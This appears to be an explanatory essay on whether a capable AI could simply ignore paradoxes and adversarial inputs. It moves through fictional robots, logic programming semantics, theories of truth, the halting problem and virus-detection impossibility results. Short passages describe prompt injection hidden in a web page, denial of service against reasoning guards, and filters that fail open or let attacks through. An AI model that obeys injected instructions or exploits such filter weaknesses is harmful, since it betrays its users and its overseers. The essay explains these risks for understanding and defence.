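# Would a capable AI simply ignore paradoxes and adversarial inputs?

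## What does it mean to say that an AI would ignore a paradox?

A paradox is a statement or question that leads to a contradiction from assumptions that seem acceptable. The standard example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then what it states is the case, so it is not true. If it is not true, then that is just what it states, so it is true. Science fiction writers have long had characters use such sentences to disable thinking machines. A common reply is that a real intelligent machine would not be harmed, because it would see that the input makes no sense, ignore it and carry on. Many people say the same about adversarial inputs, which are inputs chosen to make a system fail.

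The reply that a capable AI would ignore a paradox combines several claims about different inputs and different ways of going wrong, and some of these claims are much more likely to be true than others.

### The fictional machine and the usual reply

An early machine of this sort appears in Isaac Asimov's 1941 short story "Liar!", collected in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). The robot Herbie can read minds, and its First Law forbids it to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Herbie counts hurt feelings as harm because it can perceive them, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. Two mathematicians then want it to explain the manufacturing fault that made it telepathic. Explaining would wound their pride, but withholding the explanation would hurt them too. Susan Calvin, a psychologist who studies robots, repeats both halves of this dilemma until Herbie screams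 and collapses permanently.

Herbie breaks down because its duties conflict. The scene contains no liar sentence, despite the story's title. Ignoring the question would not have saved Herbie, because its law also forbids silence. Stupidity did not cause the breakdown, since a robot that could not read minds would never have noticed the harm and would have escaped damage.

The liar sentence itself appears in "I, Mudd", a *Star Trek* television episode that first aired in November 1967. An android called Norman coordinates more than 200,000 others. In the dialogue quoted in TrekCore's *I, Mudd Quotes*, Captain Kirk tells Norman that everything the conman Harry Mudd says is a lie, and Mudd then says that he is lying. Norman reasons that if everything Mudd says is a lie, this statement is also a lie, so Mudd is telling the truth, which he cannot do because he always lies. Norman burns out, and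 the other androids shut down with it. Norman never doubts Kirk's premise. Dropping it would have stopped this derivation, but "I am lying", taken alone to mean "what I am now saying is untrue", is still a liar sentence.

The phrase people associate with such scenes, "does not compute", was a catchphrase of the 1964 comedy *My Living Doll*, and *Lost in Space* made it famous from 1965. The robot in *Lost in Space* stopped work until someone gave it a more logical command, but it did not explode. A fairly early fictional example of the sceptical reply is the *Doctor Who* story "The Green Death", in which the Doctor tries the liar paradox on a computer named BOSS, which pretends to be confused while it summons security.

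In *Can a Computer Recognize a Paradox?*, a thread on Physics Forums, Keln doubted that a program could recognise a paradox as such, but thought that "it could just ignore what it doesn't understand and move on". Another contributor called the smoking computer a storytelling device and saw no fundamental obstacle to software handling contradictory data, provided someone designs it to. A third compared this to exception handling, in which a program catches an error and resumes.

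Gams (2014) makes a bolder version of this claim in *The Unexpected Hanging Paradox from an AI Viewpoint*, a position paper published in an academic journal. He mentions "I, Mudd" and concludes that "no decent AI computing machine should fail to see the falsity" of the liar sentence. He follows the logician Arthur Prior, on whose analysis the sentence means "this is true and false", which is a contradiction and therefore false. Gams tested no machine, so his conclusion is an opinion about how a good machine ought to judge the sentence.

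### Four kinds of input

People developed these replies for paradoxes but now also apply them to at least three other kinds of input, which have little in common except that they are unwelcome.

"This sentence is false" is a paradox. An ill-posed input is a question that has no answer because a premise is missing, false or contradictory. For example, "A train leaves at noon at 60 kilometres an hour; when does it arrive?" can't be answered because it gives no distance. It isn't a paradox, since it doesn't refer to itself or lead to a contradiction. In an episode of *The Prisoner*, the hero blows up a supercomputer by asking it "Why?", which is closer to an ill-posed question than to a paradox.

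Manipulative instructions differ from paradoxes because they can be perfectly clear, and the danger comes from the system understanding them. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page, and the page contains an instruction for any AI that reads it to recommend a certain brand of kettle. Hiding instructions in material that a model reads is called prompt injection, and the model may follow them as if its user had given them.

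Finally, some inputs are difficult only because they take a lot of computation. A request for the two prime factors of a 600-digit number may be honest, consistent and clear, and have exactly one right answer. But if both factors are large, no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a useful amount of time.

One popular form of the reply, that a machine would skip whatever it cannot parse, does not apply to any of the four examples. A parser is a program that works out the structure of an input, and it can process all four. "This sentence is false" has the same grammar as "this sentence is short", so a system can treat them differently only if some later component uses the meaning of the words.

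### What the input passes through

The AI in these arguments is usually a single mind, like Norman. A working product is more often a pipeline, a chain of components that an input passes through. When a customer emails a shop's AI assistant, one program may convert the email to plain text and a second may check it for abuse. A language model may then look up the order with a software tool and draft a reply, which a final check may scan before it is sent.

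A language model is a program that developers have trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats this until it produces an end marker or reaches a limit. Reading the liar sentence takes the model about as much computation as reading any other sentence of the same length, so reading it cannot jam the model the way Mudd's words jam Norman. Any trouble would arise afterward, in the text the model writes.

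That matters more for a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The reasoning may take a few dozen tokens or many thousands, depending on the question, so operators usually set a token budget, a limit on how much the model may write before the system stops it.

A filter is any component that decides whether an input or an output may pass. Many filters are classifiers, which are trained models that give a score, such as how likely a message is to be harmful. A classifier usually does a fixed amount of computation per token, so the total depends on how long a message is, not on how confusing it is. A reasoning guard is a filter that is itself a language model and writes an analysis before its verdict. It can explain why a message is suspicious, but the computation it uses depends on how much it writes, and therefore partly on what the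 sender put in the message.

### Three ways to ignore, four ways to fail

With the parts in view, the word "ignore" turns out to cover three quite different feats.

A system may ignore an input by never processing it, as a mail server does when it drops every message from a blocked address. The system has to decide based on something other than the content, such as the sender, the length or the file type, so a liar sentence from a trusted user will get through.

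A more ambitious way to ignore an input is to process it and then discard it. One contributor to Keln's thread described a short procedure in which the system assumes that the sentence is true and checks for a contradiction, then assumes that it is false and checks again. If both assumptions fail, the system reports that the statement conflicts with itself. This works on the plain liar sentence, but the system has to read the sentence and reason about it first, so any harm that reading or reasoning could cause may already have happened.

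Ignoring an input can also mean answering without being swayed by it. The assistant with the kettle page cannot discard the page, because the user asked for a summary of it. It has to read the hostile line, understand it well enough to tell it from the user's request, and not let it affect what it does. People try to do the same when they read advertisements, though they don't always succeed.

Gams shifts between two senses of "ignore" when he says that a habitual liar's confession is "simply not allowed" and therefore false. A machine can keep a sentence out of its reasoning by forbidding it, but to conclude that the sentence is false, it has to process the paradox.

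"Stopped" is just as loosely defined. In fiction, it means the machine crashes. Real programs do crash on bad inputs. Early computers could fail when a program divided by zero, so engineers invented a special value, "not a number", for a program to store in place of an impossible result. This is a good precedent for the optimistic reply, but a narrow one, because division by zero is easy to detect when it happens.

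An endless computation is a separate failure, in which the machine keeps working but never finishes. Asimov describes this failure too, in *Runaround* (1942). An order draws a robot toward a pool of selenium, while an unusually strong instinct for self-preservation drives it away from the danger there. The robot still functions, but it is stuck in a loop between the two and is of no use to anyone.

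The system may also finish promptly and get the answer wrong. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024) points out that a chatbot that always answers questions about whether computer programs will ever halt must get some wrong, because no program can settle all such questions. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) describes a subtler mistake, in which language models treat a sentence as a contradiction when its truth depends only on itself, even though such a sentence can be consistent. For example, "This sentence is true" can be called either true or false without inconsistency. A contradiction is worse still for a program that reasons by classical logic, because any statement follows from it. A user may not notice any of these errors.

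Finally, an input can block a service for other people. If a website holds every new post until a filter has checked it, one post that ties up the filter can delay all the others. Security engineers call this denial of service, which means making a system unavailable by using up its resources or causing it to stop. A contributor to Keln's thread thought this was the closest real equivalent of the fictional paradox, and attributed such weaknesses mostly to subtle programming flaws, not to any deep inability to handle contradiction.

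If a chatbot discusses the liar sentence calmly, that is good evidence against the crash, but the chatbot could still fail in any of the other three ways.

### Five premises

For the claim to hold across all these cases, five things have to be true:

1. The system recognises the input for what it is.
2. It does so before the damage.
3. Setting the input aside is cheap.
4. The component that meets the input is as capable as the system as a whole.
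5. Refusing the input has no harmful effect of its own.

Most of the popular argument is about recognition. It is strong for simple cases, but it is less clear whether it extends to every case. Late in Keln's thread, a contributor objected that a computer cannot always recognise a paradox, citing the halting problem, the same result about programs that implies an always-answering chatbot is fallible. Another replied that the result only rules out a certain perfect checking program, and was unsure whether it applies to spotting logical paradoxes at all. Prompt injection raises a more everyday difficulty. "Send the invoice to this address" is a legitimate order when the user types it and an attack when it is hidden in a web page, so an AI cannot tell which it is from the sentence alone.

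An AI also has to recognise the problem in time. Norman calls its predicament illogical three times as it breaks down, and Herbie understands its dilemma better than the humans in the room do, so even in the stories the machines are destroyed despite spotting the problem. A reasoning model may correctly conclude that a question has no answer, but only after its operator has paid for twenty thousand tokens. An assistant that acts while it reads may already have sent an email by the time it grows suspicious.

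The comparison with exception handling assumes that detecting a bad input takes little computation. That is true of division by zero, which triggers an error automatically. But a missing premise triggers no error, and the system may have to try to solve the problem before it can tell that the problem has no solution. The total computation also has to stay low when an attacker sends a million such inputs.

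Whether an AI recognises a paradox or an adversarial input also depends on which component receives it. "A sufficiently intelligent machine" suggests that all of the machine's intelligence is available wherever an input arrives, but the first component in a pipeline may be a small classifier, since a check that runs on every message has to be inexpensive. The most capable model may never see what the classifier has blocked, or may see an adversarial input only after the classifier has wrongly let it through. Spock, the ship's first officer, sees a related weakness in the androids when he works out that Norman alone coordinates them, and the crew directs its nonsense at Norman.

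If an AI uses a filter to refuse paradoxes, its designers have to decide what happens when the filter gives no verdict. The system can fail open, letting everything through, or fail closed, letting nothing through, and either may suit an attacker. A filter that refuses readily will also produce false positives, blocking harmless inputs such as a philosophy student's honest question about the liar sentence. One contributor to Keln's thread, writing as an engineer for an imaginary space empire, assured its commander that no paradox could disable its scout ships. Each ship carries several computers of different designs, which vote on every action, and a separate controller restarts any computer that hangs. If fewer than three can be restored, the controller flies the ship to the nearest starbase, or destroys it if it can't get there. A paradox that permanently disabled enough of the computers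 would therefore still take the ship out of action.

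## What does a contradiction do to a machine that reasons by formal rules?

The real machines that most resemble Norman are formal reasoners, programs that derive conclusions by fixed logical rules. Engineers use them to check mathematical proofs and chip designs, and to answer questions from large collections of facts. A formal reasoner has no common sense, so the effect of a paradox depends on the rules its designers chose. Under some rules, one contradiction makes every answer unreliable, while under others it affects only the sentence that caused it.

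### From the liar sentence to a contradiction

The usual argument about the liar sentence takes two lines of English. Writing it out in full shows which assumptions it uses, and most remedies for the paradox give up one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) sets out a version that needs one sentence, two rules about truth and some ordinary logic. Call the sentence L, and let L mean the same as "L is not true". The rule of capture lets a reasoner go from any sentence to the claim that the sentence is true. The rule of release lets it go back, from the claim that a sentence is true to the sentence itself. The derivation then runs as follows:

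1. Either L is true or L is not true. (Logicians call this principle excluded middle.)
2. Suppose that L is true. By release, L holds. But L means "L is not true", so L is both true and not true.
3. Suppose instead that L is not true. That is what L means, so L holds. By capture, L is true, so again L is both true and not true.
4. One of the two suppositions must be right, so L is both true and not true.

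A designer can't prevent this by having the program reject every sentence that contains the words "this sentence". Suppose Max says "What Agnes says is true" and Agnes says "What Max says is not true". Neither mentions their own statement, but together the statements lead to the same contradiction. The sentence "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" is harmless on most blackboards but becomes a paradox if someone writes it in room 101, so a program would need the blackboard's location to recognise the paradox.

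Banning the word "not" would not help either. Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then 1 = 0", an example of Curry's paradox. Suppose it is true. Then what it states holds, and since it is true, 1 = 0. So if the sentence is true, then 1 = 0. But that is what the sentence states, so it is true, and therefore 1 = 0.

### Why one contradiction can ruin every answer

Classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, has a rule called explosion, by which anything at all follows from a contradiction. The proof takes four lines:

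1. P.
2. Not P.
3. P or Q. (This follows from line 1, because an "or" statement is true when either part is.)
4. Q. (At least one part of line 3 holds, and line 2 rules out P.)

The proof works for any statement Q. Suppose a hospital merges records from two clinics, and one record lists Ms Lee as allergic to penicillin while the other lists her as not allergic. From these, a classical reasoner can prove that every other patient is allergic to penicillin, and also that no other patient is. It can prove both "yes" and "no" to any question a doctor asks, so its answers carry no information about the patients. A typing error is enough to cause this, without any self-reference.

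A contradiction does not crash the reasoner, and it may stay hidden. A program that searches for proofs may find a sound proof of the statement it is given before it comes across the contradiction. It can therefore give sensible answers for months and then give a wrong one, with a proof in which every step is valid.

### One program in four systems

Not every formal reasoner uses classical logic, and a very small program shows how much the choice matters. It consists of one fact and one rule:

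- q.
- p if not p.

Suppose p is "the barber shaves himself" and q is "the barber owns a shop". The rule then comes from the old puzzle about a barber who shaves all the men in his village who do not shave themselves. The shaving has nothing to do with the shop, so ideally a reasoner could still answer questions about the shop.

| System | Is q true? | Is p true? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical logic, reading the rule as "if and only if" | Yes, and also no | Yes, and also no |
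| Standard Prolog | Yes | Never answers |
| Answer-set programming | No acceptable model | No acceptable model |
| Well-founded semantics | Yes | Undefined |

Taken literally, "p if not p" is consistent in classical logic. If p were false, the rule would make it true, so p is true and the barber shaves himself. But people usually intend such rules to be exhaustive. A timetable that lists three trains also implies that there is no fourth, and the barber of the puzzle shaves *only* the men who do not shave themselves. Logic programmers make this explicit by "completing" a program, which means treating its rules for p as the only ways p can be true. The completed rule is "p if and only if not p", which is a contradiction, so both q and not q follow by explosion. The 1994 survey *Logic Programming and Negation* warns that completing a program can make it inconsistent.

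Prolog, a programming language from the 1970s, avoids the contradiction by giving "not" a different meaning. In Prolog, "not A" succeeds if and only if the attempt to prove A fails after a finite number of steps (Apt and Doets, 1994, *A New Definition of SLDNF-Resolution*). Asked for q, Prolog finds the fact and answers yes. Asked for p, it needs "not p", so it tries to prove p, which again requires "not p", and so on. The attempt never fails because it never ends. In practice, Prolog runs until the computer is out of memory or someone stops it. This loop can also keep Prolog from reaching q. If someone asks for "p or q", standard Prolog tries p first and never gets to q, which would have let it answer yes.

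Answer-set programming, which people use for problems such as timetabling, works by guessing and checking. *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1988) introduced the method. The system guesses the complete set of true statements, then uses it to simplify the rules. If p is in the guess, the system deletes every rule that requires "not p". If p is not in the guess, it keeps those rules but removes the condition "not p", which is already met. Then it works out what follows from the simplified rules. If the result equals the guess, the guess is a stable model, also called an answer set.

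The barber program has only two candidates worth checking, because q must be in any acceptable set:

- Guess that q is the only true statement. The condition "not p" is met, so the rule becomes the plain fact p. What follows is q and p, which is more than the guess.
- Guess that q and p are both true. The condition "not p" fails, so the rule drops out. What follows is q alone, which is less than the guess.

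Each guess leads to the other, and neither leads back to itself. Gelfond and Lifschitz note the same flip for the rule on its own and conclude that it has no stable model. With q added, the program still has none, so the undisputed fact about the shop is lost too. *A primer on Answer Set Programming* counts a statement as a "yes" if it is true in all stable models. When there are no stable models, every statement passes that test, which has the same effect as explosion. In practice, the software reports that it found no answer set, so the user at least learns that something is wrong. Programmers also add rules of this shape deliberately to eliminate unwanted solutions, such as a timetable that puts one teacher in two rooms at once.

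The well-founded semantics still makes q true. In this field, a semantics is a definition of which statements a program makes true. This one has the values true, false and undefined. One way to compute it is to use the flip that made answer-set programming fail. Starting from the guess that nothing is true, the check gives q and p, which is everything that could be true. Starting from q and p, it gives q alone. After that, the results alternate between these two sets forever. A statement in both sets is true, a statement in neither is false, and a statement in only one is undefined. So q is true and p is undefined. *Founded Semantics and Constraint Semantics of Logic Rules* (2016) confirms that the well-founded semantics leaves p undefined, since p can be neither true nor false.

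This works for every program of this kind. *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2017) notes that a well-founded model always exists, but a program may have no stable model or several. The well-founded model is also quick to compute. For programs made of simple statements like p and q, a method Allen Van Gelder gave in 1989 takes time that grows at most with the square of the program's length.

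The well-founded semantics comes close to what people mean when they say a machine would ignore a paradox, because it sets aside the one bad statement and continues with the rest. This takes no intelligence, since its designers built the behaviour in decades ago. The semantics also protects only against circular rules. Its basic version cannot state a negative fact, so the hospital could not enter its two conflicting records.

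### Putting the third value to work

Researchers in answer-set programming have also found ways to recover q. *On the Computation of Paracoherent Answer Sets* (2017) describes two definitions that let a system still give answers when circular negation leaves a program with no answer set. According to *Better Paracoherent Answer Sets with Less Resources* (2019), one of them, the semi-equilibrium semantics, gives an answer whenever the program has a classical model. It also leaves as few statements undefined as possible and counts a statement as true only if the program derives it. The barber program has a classical model, in which p and q are both true, so the semantics gives an answer where q is true and only p is undefined.

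SWI-Prolog, a widely used version of Prolog, offers the well-founded semantics as an option. It relies on tabling, in which the program keeps a table of the questions it has begun to answer. If trying to prove p leads back to p, the program finds p in the table, sets the circular part aside and continues. The forum thread *Tabling meets negation! (Discussion)* recommends this approach for rules that would otherwise run forever and rules that contradict each other through negation.

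An undefined result helps only if the rest of the program checks for it. In SWI-Prolog, a program that queries an undefined statement and then prints a message will print the message, as if the statement were true. The documentation page for SWI-Prolog's *wfs.pl* describes a command that distinguishes undefined results from true ones by listing the undefined statements an answer depends on. If a programmer forgets to use it, the product may act on the paradoxical statement even though the reasoner handled it correctly.

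Hardware has a version of "p if not p". An inverter is a circuit component that turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. If its output is connected back to its input, an output of 1 becomes the input, so after a short delay the output changes to 0, which then changes it back to 1. An idealised inverter with a fixed delay therefore keeps switching back and forth, as the guesses did. A real one may instead settle at a voltage between 0 and 1, a physical counterpart of the undefined value. Neither outcome damages the circuit, and engineers deliberately connect an odd number of inverters in a ring to produce a regular pulse.

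### Keeping "true" on separate levels

Logicians proposed several remedies long before there were logic programs. In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski suggested that no language should contain its own word for truth. Statements about snow or numbers belong to a base language. A second language contains the word "true" but applies it only to sentences of the base language, and a third has a word for truth in the second. The liar sentence can't be written in any of these languages, because none has a word for truth that applies to its own sentences.

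This has a direct counterpart in programming. A program is stratified if its statements can be arranged in levels so that each rule uses "not" only on statements from a lower level. A program containing "p if not p" can't be stratified, because p would have to be on a lower level than itself. Apt, Blair and Walker proved in *Towards a Theory of Declarative Knowledge* (1988) that completing a stratified program never produces a contradiction. An early database system called NAIL! ran only stratified programs.

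Such a ban also rejects harmless programs. In many two-player games, a position is winning if some move leads to a position that is not winning for the opponent. This rule defines "winning" through "not winning", which breaks the levels. But it creates no paradox if play can never return to an earlier position, and Gelfond and Lifschitz show a small example with exactly one stable model. If the only move is from position 1 to position 2, position 1 is winning and position 2 is not. Adding a move back from 2 to 1 gives the program two stable models and no reason to prefer either. So whether the rule causes trouble depends on the facts that come with it.

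Everyday talk about truth has the same problem with levels. "It is true that it is true that 2 + 2 = 4" needs two different words for "true". Saul Kripke pointed out in 1975 that some ordinary conversations don't fit into levels. If Ann says that everything Bob says is true, her statement has to be on a higher level than all of his. If Bob says the same about Ann, his statement also has to be on a higher level than hers, which is impossible, although people can say such things without causing a paradox. No one can define "true on some level" either, because that phrase would allow a new liar sentence.

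### Kripke's third value, and the revenge problem

Kripke kept a single word "true" and let it leave some sentences undecided. His construction starts with two empty lists, one for true sentences and one for false ones. Ordinary sentences are added first, so "snow is white" goes on the true list and "snow is green" on the false list. At the next stage, "'Snow is white' is true" joins the true list because "snow is white" is already there. The process continues, through infinitely many stages if necessary, until another stage would add nothing. Mathematicians call this a fixed point.

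A sentence is grounded if it is on one of the two lists when this process, started from empty lists, reaches a fixed point. In other words, one can settle its truth value by following its references down to sentences that do not mention truth. The liar sentence is not grounded, because its reference leads only back to itself. "This sentence is true" is not grounded either, although it leads to no contradiction. By contrast, the well-founded semantics makes p false when the only rule is "p if p", because nothing else supports p.

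The problem with Ann and Bob disappears if Bob also says that snow is green. Because that statement is false, Ann is wrong to claim that everything Bob says is true. Bob's claim about Ann is then false too, and both claims are grounded. Without the remark about snow, neither would be grounded. A program therefore can't always tell from a sentence's wording whether it is grounded, and may need to know what other people said.

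Kripke allows undecided sentences and so gives up excluded middle, which stops the liar derivation at its first line. His language loses expressive power as a result. We would like to say that the liar sentence is not true, but in his language that statement has the same value as the liar sentence itself, so it can't be true either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a central problem for theories of this type is that they cannot accurately state their own solution.

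Adding a word for the missing status brings the paradox back, which philosophers call the revenge problem. If "This sentence is false" counts as neither true nor false under a theory, a critic can reply with "This sentence is not true". If the theory is then extended with "determinately true" for settled sentences, the critic can reply with "This sentence is not determinately true". The formal reasoners above avoid this by keeping the label "undefined" outside the rules. A designer who wants rules that can test for the label has to prevent a rule from testing its own conclusion, which again requires separating levels.

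### Accepting the contradiction without the explosion

Another approach is to use a paraconsistent logic, which lets the contradiction stand but stops it from spreading. Graham Priest's logic LP ("Logic of Paradox") allows a sentence to be both true and false, and treats the liar sentence as an example. LP therefore accepts the contradiction in line 4 of the liar derivation, but explosion no longer follows from it.

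In LP, the last step of the explosion proof fails. Suppose that P is both true and false, and Q is simply false. P is true, so "P or Q" is true. P is also false, so "not P" is true. Both premises are true but Q is false, so Q does not follow from them. For the barber program, LP makes p both true and false and keeps q without also deriving not q, even when the rule is read as "if and only if".

A drawback of LP is that it also blocks the same step in harmless cases. People often reason that the keys are either in the drawer or in the coat, that they are not in the drawer, and that they must therefore be in the coat. This inference is not generally valid in LP, because it fails if "the keys are in the drawer" is both true and false. A practical system has to add some way to assume that ordinary statements are consistent. Some philosophers also doubt that LP can express that a sentence is true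 and *only* true, which is a counterpart to the revenge problem. Curry's sentence about 1 = 0 needs separate treatment because it does not contain the word "not".

Cyc, a project that began in 1984 to give computers common-sense knowledge, takes a more practical approach by dividing its knowledge into many contexts, called microtheories. One context can contain the claim that vampires do not exist, while another, about a novel, contains the claim that Dracula is a vampire. When the program reasons in one context, it uses only the claims in that context and in the more general ones that context builds on, so it never uses the two claims together. The hospital could likewise keep the two clinics' records apart until someone finds out which is right. But someone has to decide where the boundaries go, and the conflict returns when a question needs facts from both sides. Separation does not help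 with the liar sentence, which contradicts itself within a single context.

### Do brains escape by taking time?

People can read the liar sentence without using any of these logics, and some researchers think this shows a deep difference between people and computers. Fraser, Solé and De las Cuevas (2021), in *Why Can the Brain (and Not a Computer) Make Sense of the Liar Paradox?*, argue that the brain copes by handling the two sides of the contradiction at different times. Awareness of a statement and awareness of its opposite presumably require different brain states, and a brain can't be in both at once. In their mathematical model, one group of brain units represents what a person is aware of, a second group draws inferences, and each influences the other. The model labels every thought with the time at which the person had it.

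Their worked example is a twelve-step version of the liar paradox. At step ten, the person concludes that a certain sentence is not true, at step eleven that it is, and at step twelve they remember reaching both conclusions. The brain holds the two conclusions one after the other, so it is never in an impossible state. It also doesn't repeat the reasoning forever, because people pay less attention to a task as they repeat it, and sooner or later something else distracts them.

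This is a reasonable account of how a physical system can represent a contradiction, but it applies just as well to a computer. A computer that prints the same twelve steps is never in two states at once either, because each cell of its memory holds a 0 or a 1 at any moment. Fraser and colleagues concede that any inference-making device can do this if it has a register that records its progress over time. Their model also consists of units with a limited number of states, which change in discrete steps by a fixed rule, so an ordinary computer could run it.

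They support the contrast by comparing the brain with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They describe the machine as a feed-forward system that lacks the brain's feedback and has to settle on one unchanging truth value. But a Turing machine can read what it wrote earlier, so its past results do influence its later steps, and a program can change a stored truth value as often as its designer likes. They also state that computers loop forever when given a liar sentence. Standard Prolog does loop forever on p, but Prolog with tabling reports that p is undefined.

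The remaining difference between brains and computer chips is their physical structure. The paper connects its model to integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on the pattern of cause and effect inside a system, not just on its inputs and outputs. If that theory is right, brains and chips may differ in whether they are conscious, but it would not follow that they differ in how well they handle a paradox.

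Spreading the steps out in time also does not prevent explosion. At the twelfth step, the person has both conclusions in mind at once, and classical logic would then allow any conclusion. People do not go on to draw unrelated conclusions, but the model has no rule that would stop them. The model's account of how the loop ends is more useful, although the paper reports no experiment on how long people think about the liar sentence. A program can also end a loop by using a time limit or a table of the questions it has already started on. A table catches the barber's loop because the same question comes up again, but because of the halting problem, no method can identify every endless computation in advance.

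## Can any filter judge every input correctly?

The halting problem is to tell, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Some programs are easy to judge. A program without loops always stops, and one whose only instruction is to go back to the start never does. A much harder example is a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists, so anyone who could tell whether this program stops would know whether the conjecture is true.

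In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem for every input. With small changes, his proof also shows that no program can perfectly filter other programs. The proof only partly applies to filters for ordinary text, because most text isn't a program.

### Turing's proof

Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* describes two obvious ways to build a halting checker and explains why both fail. The checker could run the program for a million steps and see whether it stops, but some programs stop at step 1,000,001. It could also check whether the computer's whole state, including memory, ever matches an earlier one, because the computer will then repeat itself forever. That catches some endless loops but misses a program that counts upward forever, because its state never repeats.

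To rule out every other method as well, Turing assumed that a perfect checker exists and derived a contradiction. In Evans's version, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a program called Halts reads any program and always answers correctly, either "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Someone could then write a second program, Contrary, that runs Halts on Contrary's own text and does the opposite of what the answer predicts.
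3. If Halts answers "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop, so the answer is wrong.
4. If Halts answers "runs forever", Contrary stops, so the answer is wrong again.

Neither answer is right, so a perfect checker cannot exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input.

The two cases resemble the liar derivation, where each supposition about the sentence led to its opposite. But we can resolve this contradiction without changing the rules of logic or truth, because it is easier to drop the assumption that Halts exists. If a programmer builds Contrary around a real, imperfect checker, nothing paradoxical happens. Contrary either stops or runs forever, and the checker either gives the wrong answer or never answers.

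### Do people escape the limit?

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, discussed results of this kind as the "mathematical objection" to the idea that machines can think. His example is a question that specifies a machine and asks whether it will ever answer "yes" to anything. If the specified machine is related in a certain way to the one answering, the answer will be wrong or will never come. Critics took this as a limitation that people do not share.

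Turing replied that no one had proved that the human mind is free of such limits. He added that people make too many mistakes to feel superior when a machine makes one, and that a person who stumps one machine has beaten only that machine, since another might answer the same question correctly.

A simple question shows that he had a point. If you ask a friend, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", and insist on a yes or a no, she can't answer correctly. If she says "no", the right answer was "yes". If she says "yes", she did not answer "no", so the right answer was "no". She can see exactly what is wrong with the question and still can't answer it correctly, while anyone who hears her reply can say what the right answer was. This shows that someone can be unable to give a correct answer for reasons unrelated to intelligence, though it doesn't prove that people have all the limits that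 computers have.

### A virus that runs the virus detector

A virus detector is a filter for programs. Fred Cohen, who wrote an early computer virus in 1983 as a security experiment, applied Turing's argument to such filters. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The proof, which he had already set out in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), starts with any proposed detector, D. It then imagines a program that runs D on itself and acts against the verdict:

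- If D answers "virus", the program infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D has given a false positive.
- If D answers "not a virus", the program infects another program. It is therefore a virus, and D has missed it.

The proof depends on three assumptions: the program can run D or a copy of it, D always gives one of the two answers, and D never errs. If the first two hold, D must err on at least one input.

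Evans reaches the same conclusion without a program that runs the detector. The proof takes any program P, redirects everything it writes to temporary files that the computer later deletes, and adds a final step that infects a real file. The combined program infects a real file if and only if P stops. A perfect virus detector could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

### Two stronger results

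Cohen also held that for any particular virus, someone could build a detector that catches it. David Chess and Steve White showed in 2000 that this is not always possible if the detector must give no false positives. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) explains that Cohen's proof produces a different virus for each detector, while Chess and White describe a single virus that no detector identifies perfectly. Their virus is a family of programs that can produce one another, because each may replace part of its own code. For any proposed detector, there is a program that belongs to the family only if the detector classifies it as outside the family. Having a copy of the virus to study does not help. A detector can still catch the whole family, but only by also blocking some programs outside it.

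Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the limit from viruses to almost anything a program might do. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) states it in terms of a set of permitted behaviours, where a program's behaviour means which inputs it accepts. If some programs behave in a permitted way and others do not, no program can correctly sort every program into those two groups. For example, no filter can determine for every login program whether it would ever accept a wrong password. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which a filter can answer easily.

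### The record player that inspects each record

Hofstadter tells a story about such a filter in *Contracrostipunctus*, a dialogue in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The Crab buys a record player that the salesman says can reproduce any sound. The Tortoise studies its design and brings a record called "I Cannot Be Played on Record Player 1", whose sounds shake the machine to pieces. The Crab buys a better model, and the Tortoise makes another record for it. Achilles suggests a low-fidelity player that can't reproduce the dangerous sounds, but it would then fail to play some records.

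The Crab then designs Record Player Omega. A camera scans each record before it plays, and a small computer calculates what the sounds would do to the phonograph. If they would break it, another device takes large parts of the phonograph apart and rebuilds them in a form that the sounds can't harm. Omega detects dangerous input in advance and avoids the damage, which is what people expect a capable AI to do.

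Achilles assumes that the Tortoise has lost, but the Tortoise only asks whether he knows Gödel's incompleteness theorem. By this theorem, any consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic, and whose rules a program can check, leaves some true statements of arithmetic unproved. We never learn what happened to Omega. But Omega rebuilds only its phonograph, not the camera and computer that it must use on every record. A record that is harmless to play might have a groove pattern that the computer can never finish analysing. The Crab could add a second computer to protect the first, but then the second would have to examine every record. This thought experiment shows that a screening part which protects the rest of the machine must itself deal with hostile input, though it doesn't prove that every screening part has a weakness.

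### What a real filter can give up

Cohen's proof rules out only a detector that meets all of his assumptions, so a designer can build a useful one by relaxing an assumption. The simplest way is to accept false positives. A detector that blocks every program misses no viruses, and a less extreme one might block only programs that can modify other programs. Such a detector would block Cohen's program, which would then do no harm. Cohen suggested accepting some false positives and some missed viruses in order to catch a large number of viruses. He also warned that cautious restrictions on sharing tend to grow until users can hardly exchange anything.

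A designer can also allow a third verdict, "don't know". This lets the detector avoid misclassifying Cohen's program, but the system still has to either run or block any program that gets this verdict. If it runs them, an attacker can write a virus that spreads whenever the verdict is anything other than "virus". If it blocks them, it will also block harmless programs that were too hard to analyse.

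A time limit leads to the same choice. Suppose a detector simulates each program it examines. Cohen's program runs the detector, so the detector would have to simulate itself simulating the program, and so on without end. A time limit would stop the simulation but leave the detector without a verdict.

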